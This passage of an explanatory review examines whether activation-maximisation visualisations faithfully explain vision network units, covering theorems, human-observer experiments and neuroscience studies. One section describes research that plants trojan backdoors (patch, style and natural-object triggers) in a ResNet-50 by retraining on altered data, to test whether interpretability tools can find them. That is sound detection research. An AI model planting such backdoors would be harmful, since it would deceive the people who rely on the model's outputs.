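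Both researchers worked at Leap Laboratories. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes Rumbelow in its profile *Jessica Rumbelow* as chief executive of the venture-funded company. In the comments under *Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup*, the company said it would probably sell access to its "interpretability engine". The researchers therefore had a commercial interest in showing that such methods work. This adds to the case for an independent replication, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

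### Using a prototype to predict errors

Tagade and Rumbelow also came closer to testing faithfulness by using the pictures to predict how ResNet-18 would classify new photographs. The prototype for "academic gown" showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted lower accuracy for darker-skinned people in gowns. Accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size with the 50 photographs per group that they describe.

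The face was much fainter in the prototype for "mortarboard", the flat cap worn with the gown. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would mistake a mortarboard for a gown if the photograph also showed a face. Accuracy on mortarboards fell from 92.3% without a face to 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. This result supports the prototypes better than their path similarity does, because the prediction could have failed. But someone who had looked through the training photographs might have made the same prediction, and the study did not test this.

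### Starting from a photograph

Another method that ran the check starts its search from a real photograph $x_0$. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) exaggerates whatever in the photograph excites the unit, and keeps the activations $f_\ell$ of an early layer close to their original values:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[s(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\big|f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\big|\Big],$$

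where $\tau$ is a random crop with a little added noise. The test covered 1,751 photographs from 50 classes, and used Pearson correlation between pairs of images. It left out the comparison between each altered image and its own starting photograph, which would have been trivially high. Conventional visualisations again did badly. The altered images did better than the photographs themselves, so an above-natural score is possible when the test compares images in pairs.

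An unaltered photograph already passes the check, so part of this success comes from the starting point. The penalty also matters, because when the search began from the same photographs with $\lambda = 0$, the activations moved towards those of conventional visualisations. A very large $\lambda$ kept activations natural in the early layers but lowered the scores in later ones, and intermediate values worked best. This is good evidence that a regulariser can keep activations natural during maximisation, although it does so by tying the result to one photograph.

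Even a well-constrained picture from the same method can mislead. When the researchers raised the "school bus" output on a photograph of an iguana, the search substantially changed the image to add features of a bus. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the original, although "school bus" was among the outputs that the photograph suppressed most. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a mask that shows the altered image only where the original photograph already activated the unit.

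## What a maximum can and cannot tell about a function

Even when a search finds the input that excites a unit most, a researcher still has to infer from it how the unit responds to other inputs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos et al.), which introduced the path-similarity check, also proves that this inference carries no useful guarantee for most kinds of function.

### Predicting a unit from its extremes

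The proof treats a unit as a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The user receives the inputs $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ with the lowest and highest activations, and the activations $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ at those inputs. This is more than users get in practice, because real searches usually stop at a local maximum and often skip the minimum.

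The user then has to predict $f(x)$ for every other input, using a rule that Geirhos and colleagues call a decoder. The decoder can be any rule, including a person's judgement, and its error is the largest gap between prediction and activation over all inputs. They chose prediction as the test because researchers claim that visualisations help them understand a unit, and someone who understands a unit should be able to predict something about its response to a new input. They accept that others may define understanding differently.

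Proposition 1 gives a decoder that works for every unit. It predicts the midpoint of the two activations everywhere, and since no activation lies outside the range,

$$\max_x \left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\min} + f_{\max}}{2} \right| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

If activations run from 0 to 1, a user who predicts 0.5 for every image is never wrong by more than 0.5. This prediction rule uses only the minimum and maximum activations and ignores the two images that produce them.

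According to Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee a smaller error, so the images do not improve the guarantee. For any decoder and any unit $f$ from one of several broad classes, including neural networks, the same class contains a unit $f'$ that has the same extremes at the same inputs and for which the decoder's error is at least $(f'_{\max} - f'_{\min})/2$.

Theorem 2 concerns the easier question of whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Again, for every decoder and every non-constant unit, the class contains a unit with the same extremes for which the decoder gets some input wrong.

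Both proofs rest on the same short argument. Two units with the same extremes look identical to the user, so the decoder makes the same prediction $p$ for both. If their activations at some input are $a$ and $b$, then

$$\max\big(|a - p|,\, |b - p|\big) \ge \frac{|a - b|}{2}.$$

The rest of the proof constructs two such units whose outputs differ by the whole range at the midpoint between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$. One stays at the minimum until the midpoint and then climbs. The other reaches the maximum by the midpoint and stays there.

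### Two units with the same visualisation

A possible objection is that these units have flat stretches, so each has many highest or lowest inputs, and a user who saw all of them could tell the units apart. A small change to the construction removes this loophole. Let $x$ be a single number between 0 and 1, and write

$$f(x) = 9.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 9.778\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.1),$$
$$g(x) = 0.022\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 9.778\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9),$$

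with the coefficients rounded. Each is a neural network with two hidden neurons. Both rise all the way from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so each has exactly one minimum and one maximum, and these are the same for both.

| Input $x$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 1 |
| $g(x)$ | 0 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |

Suppose $x$ measures how clearly an image shows a golf ball. Then $f$ responds almost fully to a faint trace of one, while $g$ responds only to a nearly perfect one. Activation maximisation returns the same perfect golf ball for both. At $x = 0.5$ their activations differ by about 0.98, so any single prediction based on that image is wrong by at least about 0.49 for one of the two units.

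### Which assumptions help

Knowing more about the unit could rule out one member of such a pair. Geirhos and colleagues worked through a list of assumptions, and the table summarises their answers, which are the same for exact and approximate prediction.

| What the user knows about the unit | Can they predict $f(x)$? | Can they tell which extreme $f(x)$ is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
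| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| Its steepness never exceeds a known limit $L$ | No | Only for small $L$ |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs rise | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
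| It is a multiple of one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means the user has no guarantee, though some predictions may still be right. Convexity helps a little, since the unavoidable error proved for convex units is a quarter of the range instead of half.

The limit on steepness is called a Lipschitz constant. It means that moving a distance $r$ from one input to another changes the activation by at most $Lr$. Geirhos and colleagues prove that it doesn't help when

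$$L\,|x_{\max} - x_{\min}| \ge 2\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min}).$$

In the example above, this covers every limit of 2 or more, and $f$ and $g$ reach a slope of 9.8. The exception for small $L$ is also narrower than the table suggests. If the user knew that $L = 1.5$, they could work out that the activation at $x$ is at most $1.5x$ and at least $1 - 1.5(1 - x)$. The activation would then be closer to the minimum for $x$ below 1/3 and closer to the maximum for $x$ above 2/3. At $x = 0.5$ it could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, so the user couldn't tell which it was closer to.

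If a function's steepness has a known limit $L$, its maximum can be used to predict its values at nearby inputs, and a smaller $L$ extends the range of those predictions. An ordinary image classifier can change its answer after an invisible change to the image, so its $L$ is large and the predictions hold only very close to the maximum. *Don't trust your eyes* notes that robust networks tend to have lower Lipschitz constants, which is a reason to trust their visualisations somewhat more.

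The result for weighted sums is surprising, because a weighted sum is about the simplest unit there is. Consider two units that look at an image of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$f(x) = 0.98\,x_1 + 0.02\,(1 - x_2), \qquad g(x) = 0.02\,x_1 + 0.98\,(1 - x_2).$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are highest when the first pixel is white and the second black, and lowest when the colours are swapped. But $f$ depends almost entirely on the first pixel and $g$ on the second, so when both pixels are white, $f$ gives 0.98 and $g$ gives 0.02. The maximum shows whether lightening or darkening each pixel raises the output, but not by how much.

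### Maxima found with a penalty

The theorems concern maxima found without a regulariser, but nearly everyone who uses activation maximisation adds one. Geirhos and colleagues remark that regularisation could make weighted sums predictable, and the two-pixel units show how. Suppose the search subtracts the squared distance from mid-grey, $(x_1 - 0.5)^2 + (x_2 - 0.5)^2$, from the activation. Setting the gradient to zero gives each pixel the value 0.5 plus half its weight, so the maximum is at $(0.99, 0.49)$ for $f$ and $(0.51, 0.01)$ for $g$. The two pictures now differ, and a user who knows the penalty can calculate both weights exactly.

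This works only because the user knows that the unit is a weighted sum. For an unknown unit, it is possible to work out what a penalised maximum reveals, although *Don't trust your eyes* doesn't do so. If $x^*$ maximises $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, then no input does better on that objective, so every input satisfies

$$s(x) \le s(x^*) + \lambda\,\big(R(x) - R(x^*)\big).$$

This sets an upper limit on the activation of every image. Suppose the visualisation has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 4, with $\lambda = 1$. An image with a penalty of 1 can then have an activation of at most 7, and one with a penalty of 6 can have at most 12. But there is no lower limit above the unit's minimum. The unit could respond to the image with a penalty of 1 at 7 or not at all, and the visualisation would be the same.

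A penalty therefore tells the user somewhat more than a plain maximum, because the ceiling is lower for images with small penalties. The central difficulty remains, since two units can still share a visualisation and respond very differently to the same photograph. The ceiling also holds only if the search found the true maximum of its objective. That is risky to assume, because Görgün and colleagues found that photographs usually activated inner units of ResNet50 more than regularised visualisations did.

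### Dataset examples and other finite sets

Geirhos and colleagues say that their argument about how little a maximum guarantees also applies to real photographs from a dataset, which a critic might recommend instead of synthesised images. Two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and behave very differently elsewhere, even close to those points.

This is an old problem in the mathematics of learning from data. *Optimal Learning* (Binev, Bonito et al., 2022) studies how accurately one can reconstruct a function from limited measurements. It considers all the functions that fit the measurements and any prior assumptions, and finds the smallest ball that contains them. The centre of the ball is the best guess, and its radius is the smallest error that anyone can guarantee. In Proposition 1 and Theorem 1, the midpoint is the centre and half the range is the radius. Binev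 and colleagues point out that without any assumptions, there is no guarantee on the error away from the data.

Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't help much. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) shows that for networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 neurons and weights of at most 2, reconstructing an unknown network to an accuracy of about 0.001 everywhere would require trying more inputs than there are atoms in the universe. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't avoid this. An ordinary photograph supplies far more than 15 inputs, so no practical collection of photographs could guarantee that accuracy.

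*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. Visualisations, photographs and written descriptions therefore all fail if the standard is accuracy on every possible input, so the proof is a poor argument for preferring dataset examples to visualisations.

Photographs have an advantage if the standard is average accuracy and researchers choose the photographs at random. Berner and colleagues note that reconstructing a network accurately on average takes far fewer examples, and that the number needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Estimating how often a unit is more than half active is a simpler task, and 1,000 random photographs are enough to do it to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. In the one-dimensional example, $f$ is more than half active on about 95% of inputs and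 $g$ on about 5%, so ten random inputs would nearly always be enough to tell them apart.

Extremes are still uninformative under this milder standard. Averaged over all inputs from 0 to 1, the activations of $f$ and $g$ differ by 0.88, so any prediction has an average error of at least 0.44 on one of them. Geirhos and colleagues also say that their results hold for average error, up to a factor that depends on the number of dimensions. Their reason is that different measures of distance are equivalent. This is true for lists of numbers but not for functions in general, since a narrow spike can be tall and still have almost no average height. Their conclusion still holds, because in any number of dimensions one unit can be low everywhere except very close to the maximum, and another can be high everywhere except very close to the minimum.

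Top dataset examples share this weakness, because researchers also select them for high activation. Whether an input was chosen for its activation or at random matters more than whether it is synthetic or real.

### Guarantees and trained networks

The theorems show that misleading units exist in each class, but not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily learn, and that whole families of similar functions would also work. Estimating how often such units arise would require knowing which functions training tends to produce from realistic data, which they leave as an open problem.

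The table's row for trained networks assumes very little about training. A network belongs to that class if it minimises the average error on some data, and the proof picks data that suit the counterexample. A researcher who studies an ImageNet classifier knows much more than this. The theorem would still be true if 95 out of 100 real units with a given visualisation behaved like $f$, and a user who always predicted $f$ would then be right 95 times.

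A user can therefore predict a particular unit well. Geirhos and colleagues reply that the same user would fail to predict another unit with the same extremes, and can't tell in advance which of the two they have. This objection is strong when the stakes are high and the user needs certainty about a single unit, but weaker when someone studies thousands of units and can tolerate some errors, as long as units that mislead the user in this way are rare.

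They also showed that someone can alter a network to change its visualisations while keeping its behaviour on ordinary images almost the same. For unaltered networks, the evidence has to come from measurements.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect on a network's performance comes from its highest activations. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn, recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and added up the sizes of the changes. They then calculated the share of this total that came from the photographs with the highest activations.

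| Photographs included | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top half | 77.5% |

The top 100 photographs are 0.2% of the total, and although each matters about seven or eight times as much as an average photograph, together they account for very little. The measure counts small changes in either direction, which may somewhat inflate the share of ordinary photographs, but the gap is too large for this to explain easily.

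These figures matter more because some units respond to different things at lower activations, not just to the same things more weakly. One channel in a late layer was roughly consistent, responding to different kinds of bird at different levels. But another unit, neuron 136, responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dogs at lower ones, so a perfect picture of its maximum would show a snowy scene and no hint of the dogs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) also found that the mix of matching concepts changed with the activation level in a sample of 100 random units in a ResNet18.

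Descriptions based on the whole range of activations also predict activations better. Oikarinen and Weng described each unit as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to photographs at all activation levels, and then had a separate model use the description to predict the unit's activations on new photographs. On ResNet-50, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best of three earlier methods that concentrate on high activations. Part of the gain may come from allowing up to ten concepts per unit instead of a single description.

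*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared descriptions of features, varying only the choice of examples. One language model described sparse autoencoder features of another, Gemma 2 9B, from samples of text. The descriptions scored 0.76 on average when the samples were drawn at random from the feature's whole range of activation, 0.74 when they came from set levels of activation, and 0.66 when they were the examples that activated the feature most strongly. Scores varied widely between features, and showing the model more examples soon stopped helping.

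The theorems prove only that what a unit responds to most strongly can differ from what it ordinarily responds to. These studies show that this happens often enough in trained networks to affect explanations. They don't measure how badly visualisations mislead, because none of them tested synthetic images.

A maximum can still settle some questions. A single image of static that excites the "bell pepper" output refutes the claim that only peppers excite it, however unusual the image is. A visualisation can also suggest something to test on photographs. In a poster on their work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore and to form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

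### Two ways forward

Geirhos and colleagues see two ways to get more reliable explanations. Researchers could abandon activation maximisation for something radically different, or they could make much stronger assumptions about the network. Sampling images at several chosen activation levels is a partial step towards the first.

Stronger assumptions help only if they are true of the network, so its designers would have to build them in. Based on the table, one option is to make units closer to linear. Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs that this would work in 84 units of Inception-V1, using earlier measurements of how easily people could interpret each one. For each unit, they started searches from 20 highly activating photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients, which is zero if the unit is linear along the path. Units whose gradients turned less in the first steps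 tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between angle and interpretability. The correlation weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary, and they did not train a network to be more linear and test whether its visualisations became more reliable.

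## Tests with human observers, planted features and living neurons

Someone who has understood a unit from its visualisation should be able to predict how the unit responds to new photographs. Geirhos and colleagues proved that a maximum cannot guarantee such predictions, but a visualisation may still help most of the time. Experiments can measure how often it does.

### Choosing the more activating photograph

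Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believe was the first such test on units inside a network. They tested channels of Inception V1, using visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues.

In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. These reference images were either all visualisations or all photographs. The participant then looked at two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and tried to choose the one that activates the channel more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

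In the first experiment, ten people answered correctly 82% (±4) of the time with visualisations and 92% (±2) with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. Without reference images, they were close to chance. The visualisations helped, but less than the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. With photographs, people also reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident in them. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72% with visualisations and 91% with photographs.

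Photographs did better in most layers. They also did better for channels that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret, so an unlucky choice of channels doesn't explain the result. Inexperience doesn't explain it either, since people who knew the technique, or at least convolutional networks, did no better than lay people.

The task may favour photographs, however, because the test images were also photographs. If all nine reference photographs show dogs on grass, a participant can pick the new photograph of a dog on grass without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to cover natural inputs. That justifies testing on photographs, but it doesn't show whether participants learned what causes the activation or only matched similar scenes.

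### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) removed this shortcut. Both test images were copies of one photograph that strongly activated the channel, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different part. In one copy, the square covered the area where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, the area where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more, so they needed to know which part of the scene mattered. Visualisations should help with this task if, as their defenders argue, they separate a cause from the things that usually accompany it.

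The study used 18 channels of the same network and the same visualisation method. Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also completed every trial to estimate the best performance to expect.

| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Two researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
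| Five photographs and four visualisations | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |

Visualisations and photographs each raised people's accuracy by 7 percentage points over having no help. This gain looks small beside what two rules achieve without reference images. Always choosing the copy that shows more of the main object would be right 63% of the time, and so would always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer patch.

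Photographs no longer did better than visualisations in the newer task, which used crowd workers. The change of participants is probably not the reason, because photographs again did better when the researchers repeated the earlier two-photograph task with crowd workers. It is more likely that part of the original lead came from participants matching similar scenes. The newer task did not show the advantage claimed for visualisations either.

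People who saw visualisations also agreed with each other less than people who saw photographs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, pairs of participants scored 0.14 with visualisations and 0.33 with photographs. Participants apparently interpreted the same visualisations differently.

A square of fixed size is imprecise because it may miss part of what drives a channel or cover something else as well. People did better when the two squares differed more in their effects. They found a few channels easy but scored close to chance on most. A more precise test might show a difference between the kinds of reference image.

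Both experiments used the 2017 method, and newer methods seem to do better. MACO beat it in the covering task, Görgün and colleagues found VITAL better still, and raters found EnergyDPS images clearer than MACO's. But none of those studies included a group that worked from photographs alone, so it is unknown whether any newer method beats photographs.

### Larger networks and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the two-photograph task to nine networks. They ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. For each network, the researchers chose 84 units at random and recruited at least 63 people.

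On each of the nine networks, people answered correctly about 80% of the time with photographs as references, and less often with visualisations. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

Scores with visualisations tended to be lower for networks that classify more accurately. This may reflect the search more than the networks. Researchers had tuned the method of Olah and colleagues mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity penalty for each network, but left the method's other settings unchanged. The same method does badly on modern networks in the MACO experiments, so a better regulariser might have reduced the drop in scores.

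One comparison supports training the network differently. People predicted units' responses to photographs significantly better from the visualisations of a robust ResNet-50 than from those of an ordinary one, and only GoogLeNet's visualisations were as useful. Engstrom and colleagues had judged by eye that robust networks give more readable pictures, and in this comparison the pictures were also more informative. Even for the robust network, though, photographs helped people far more than visualisations did.

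Zimmermann and colleagues then made the question harder. The two test photographs had come from the very top and bottom of the unit's range, but now the activating photograph came from around the 99th percentile of its activations. For an ordinary ResNet-50, accuracy with visualisations dropped close to chance. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

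This is the most direct evidence from people that they can learn little about a unit's more ordinary responses from its maximum. The activations formed a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the harder photographs belonged to a separate group of inputs that the unit responds to differently, which would have made the question unfair. The drop for photographs fits the argument from the theorems, because the reference photographs were extremes as well.

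*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes a related criticism of studies in which people rate a written description of a neuron against its most activating inputs. Such ratings can't show whether the description fits weaker activations, or whether every input that matches the description activates the neuron.

### Right answers by elimination

Later work found a fault in the two-photograph task. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000. People should learn almost nothing from these about what the unit detects, so accuracy should have dropped to chance, 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people).

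The participants could still rule out one test photograph because it resembled the weakly activating references. If those references showed corn, for example, a participant could reject the photograph of corn without knowing what activates the unit strongly. This raises scores more for some networks than for others, so comparing each score with the network's own baseline can reverse a ranking. In the 2023 data, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23.

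An 82% success rate therefore overstates how well people understood the channels. The finding that photographs helped people more than visualisations is more secure, because it held when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones (73% against 64%).

Colin and colleagues then used two tasks in which people could not find the answer by eliminating a second image. In one, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 people and sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. On a scale where chance is 50, the median location score was 86 for an ordinary transformer trained on labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four foundation models of similar size (networks trained on very large collections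 for many uses). Models that performed better on other tasks did not tend to score higher, much as in the 2023 study.

Every participant saw a MACO visualisation, nine photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active. The study therefore can't show what the visualisation contributed or how MACO compares with photographs.

Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though it had the lowest location score of the six. This is a reason to distrust people's own sense of understanding. When participants rate only how clear a set of images looks, as with EnergyDPS, their ratings could reflect confidence rather than understanding.

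Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, ran a similar test with an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, instead of people. The model had to predict which of two similar photographs activates a sparse autoencoder feature more. For DINOv3 features on bird photographs, it was right 66.3% of the time when given the most activating examples and 73.0% when also given examples with low activation.

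Adding a further kind of evidence raised this figure to 74.8%. Gu and colleagues took a real photograph, raised or lowered one feature in the network's activations, and used a decoder to turn the result back into an image. These images are synthetic, but they show a change from an ordinary input rather than the result of a search for a maximum. The gain was small, and on general ImageNet photographs the same addition lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%. Showing what fails to excite the feature, which a maximum leaves out, gave a larger and more consistent gain.

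### Finding a planted trigger

All of these tests use questions about photographs, so real examples have an advantage. Synthetic images may be more useful for finding behaviour that no available photograph would reveal. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger is present. Because the researchers had planted the triggers, they knew what a correct explanation should show.

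They planted the rules by retraining the network on ImageNet with a small share of altered images or labels. There were three kinds of trigger, with four of each:

- a small patch pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face that turns any image into a "bullfrog";
- a style applied to the whole photograph, such as the texture of elephant skin, which makes the network answer "ice cream";
- an object that appears naturally in the scene, such as a fork, which makes it answer "cicada".

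The network lost only 2.9 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of images, and the natural objects on 31% to 43%.

For each method, Casper and colleagues generated 100 images per trojan and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. A separate group of 100 people then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with averages over the four triggers of each kind.

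| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class output, Fourier coordinates | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier coordinates | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Class output, image drawn by a small network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Inner neurons, image drawn by a small network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
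| Robust feature-level adversary | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| The same, with a retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The first four rows cover ordinary activation maximisation. The version using Fourier coordinates, which Olah and colleagues introduced, did no better than guessing. In the other version, a small network generates the image, much as in the indirect encoding of the 2014 fooling experiments, and the search adjusts that network's weights. With the same classifier and units, this change raised the score for the class outputs from 12% to 37%. How the search represents an image can therefore determine whether people learn anything from the result, as defenders of regularisation would expect.

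Casper and colleagues found pictures of inner neurons less useful than pictures of the class output, even though they chose the ten neurons whose amplification most raised the target class's output. They suspect that several neurons detect a trigger together and that single neurons also respond to irrelevant things.

TABOR, an older tool for detecting trojans, searches for a trigger with penalties on its size and shape. An adversarial patch is an image optimised to make the network give the wrong answer when pasted into many different photographs. The robust feature-level adversary, which did best of the single methods, makes such a patch by adjusting the internal values of an image generator. SNAFUE starts from these patches and looks for natural images that the network represents similarly.

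The best single method is still a search for a high class score, with a learned prior. This is good evidence that better constraints can make a maximum more informative, because participants had to name something the network responded to. But unlike an ordinary visualisation, the method's patch also has to work inside real photographs. A complete synthetic picture of a cicada could excite the "cicada" output without containing a fork, while a patch that makes the network classify many ordinary scenes as cicadas is more likely to reveal the rule. Casper and colleagues did not test the generator without the photographs, so it is unknown how much the prior and the setting each contributed.

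Even when people saw the images from all nine methods, they found the trigger less than half the time, and nearly every method failed on styles. Success also varied greatly between similar triggers. When people saw the small network's pictures of the class output, 97% identified the smiley face but only 1% identified a strawberry patch.

The benchmark may be easier than real debugging, since trojans are unusually strong associations and participants only had to pick the answer from a list. It also favours methods with a natural-image prior, because the researchers chose triggers that the public would recognise. A method would therefore not score worse on this benchmark if its prior hid every non-robust feature.

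Casper and colleagues did not include a group that saw dataset examples. Such a group would have had little chance of identifying the patch and style triggers, because ordinary photographs don't contain them. It might have done well on the natural-object triggers, because some ordinary photographs contain forks and the network classifies some of those as cicadas.

They also tried to replace the human participants with CLIP. CLIP's average confidence in the right trigger was only 6% for the method that helped people most. Its highest average, 21%, was for Fourier pictures of the class output, with which people had done no better than chance. A CLIP score therefore can't replace a test with people, though these results don't invalidate the CLIP scores in studies such as VITAL, because matching a distorted picture to a trigger is harder than recognising the class of a realistic one.

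### Synthetic images for living neurons

Neuroscientists use activation maximisation to find what excites cells in the visual cortex. They can't compute a gradient through a brain, so one approach runs the search on a model of the cell:

1. Show an animal many images and record the cell's responses.
2. Train an artificial network to predict those responses.
3. Search for the image that maximises the predicted response.
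4. Show this image to the animal and measure what the cell does.

The last step is a check on the result that most work on artificial networks lacks. If the search had only exploited a quirk of the model, the image would probably fail to excite the cell.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, did this in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, in macaque monkeys. Their synthetic images raised the activity of chosen sites above naturally occurring levels. In other trials, they tried to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. This worked better than any earlier method, though not perfectly.

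The natural level depends on which images the researchers use for comparison. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, the experiment's data include 640 naturalistic pictures, each showing a rendered object, such as a car or a face, on an unrelated background. A photograph outside this set might excite a site as much as the synthetic images did.

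Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, applied the same approach to the primary visual cortex of mice. Their model had three convolutional layers shared by all the recorded neurons, followed by a separate weighted sum for each neuron. An early version of the study, *Inception in visual cortex*, reports that the synthetic images activated their target cells significantly better than the comparison stimuli did. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that the team found the best stimuli for some cells were checkerboards or sharp corners, rather than the simple edges that textbooks say cells at this stage detect.

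In an artificial network, a checkerboard in a visualisation is often a by-product of how the layers shrink the image. The recordings suggest that, for some cells, it would have been a mistake to dismiss a checkerboard in the output of Walker's model as such a by-product.

A second approach guides the search with the cell's own responses instead of a model. Ponce and colleagues used it on macaques in 2019. A generator turned codes into images, the animal saw the images, and a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient, kept and recombined the codes that produced the strongest responses. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) tested the approach systematically on units of artificial networks.

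*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior*, a later study of this kind, used a generator trained to turn CaffeNet activations back into images, as DGN-AM did. The generator can draw objects, but many of its input codes produce arbitrary mixtures of contours, colours and textures that resemble nothing in particular. The prior therefore allows unnatural images, and the search keeps them if the cell responds.

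These experiments show that an image can strongly excite a cell even if it looks unlike anything in the world, so a visualisation's strange appearance is not enough to show that it is unfaithful. The experiments don't show that the noisy images produced by unregularised optimisation on a classifier are equally informative, because the images in these studies came from constrained searches or had to excite a real cell.

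### What strong driving leaves out

A strong recorded response to a synthetic image confirms the cell's activity at one input. The golf-ball units $f$ and $g$ would both pass this test because they share a maximum. Distinguishing them would require recordings with less perfect images.

One picture can't show everything that a cell in the visual cortex responds to. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026) reports that most of these cells respond strongly to images with little or no connection in meaning. A single neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Perhaps these images share some small feature that people overlook in the whole scene. The image that activates the neuron most might contain that feature, but a viewer couldn't tell from it that trucks and bridges contain the feature too.

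An image's resemblance to a neuron's most exciting image is also a poor guide to how strongly the neuron will respond. In mouse primary visual cortex, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) compared a varied set of images that should still excite a neuron with two sets of controls: randomly changed versions of its most exciting image, and patches from natural images. All the controls were closer to the most exciting image, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images. Yet the randomly changed images produced only 55% of the response that the varied ones did, and the natural patches also produced much weaker responses. A neuron can therefore stay active after some large changes to its most exciting image but respond much less after many smaller ones, and that image alone doesn't show which changes will weaken the response.

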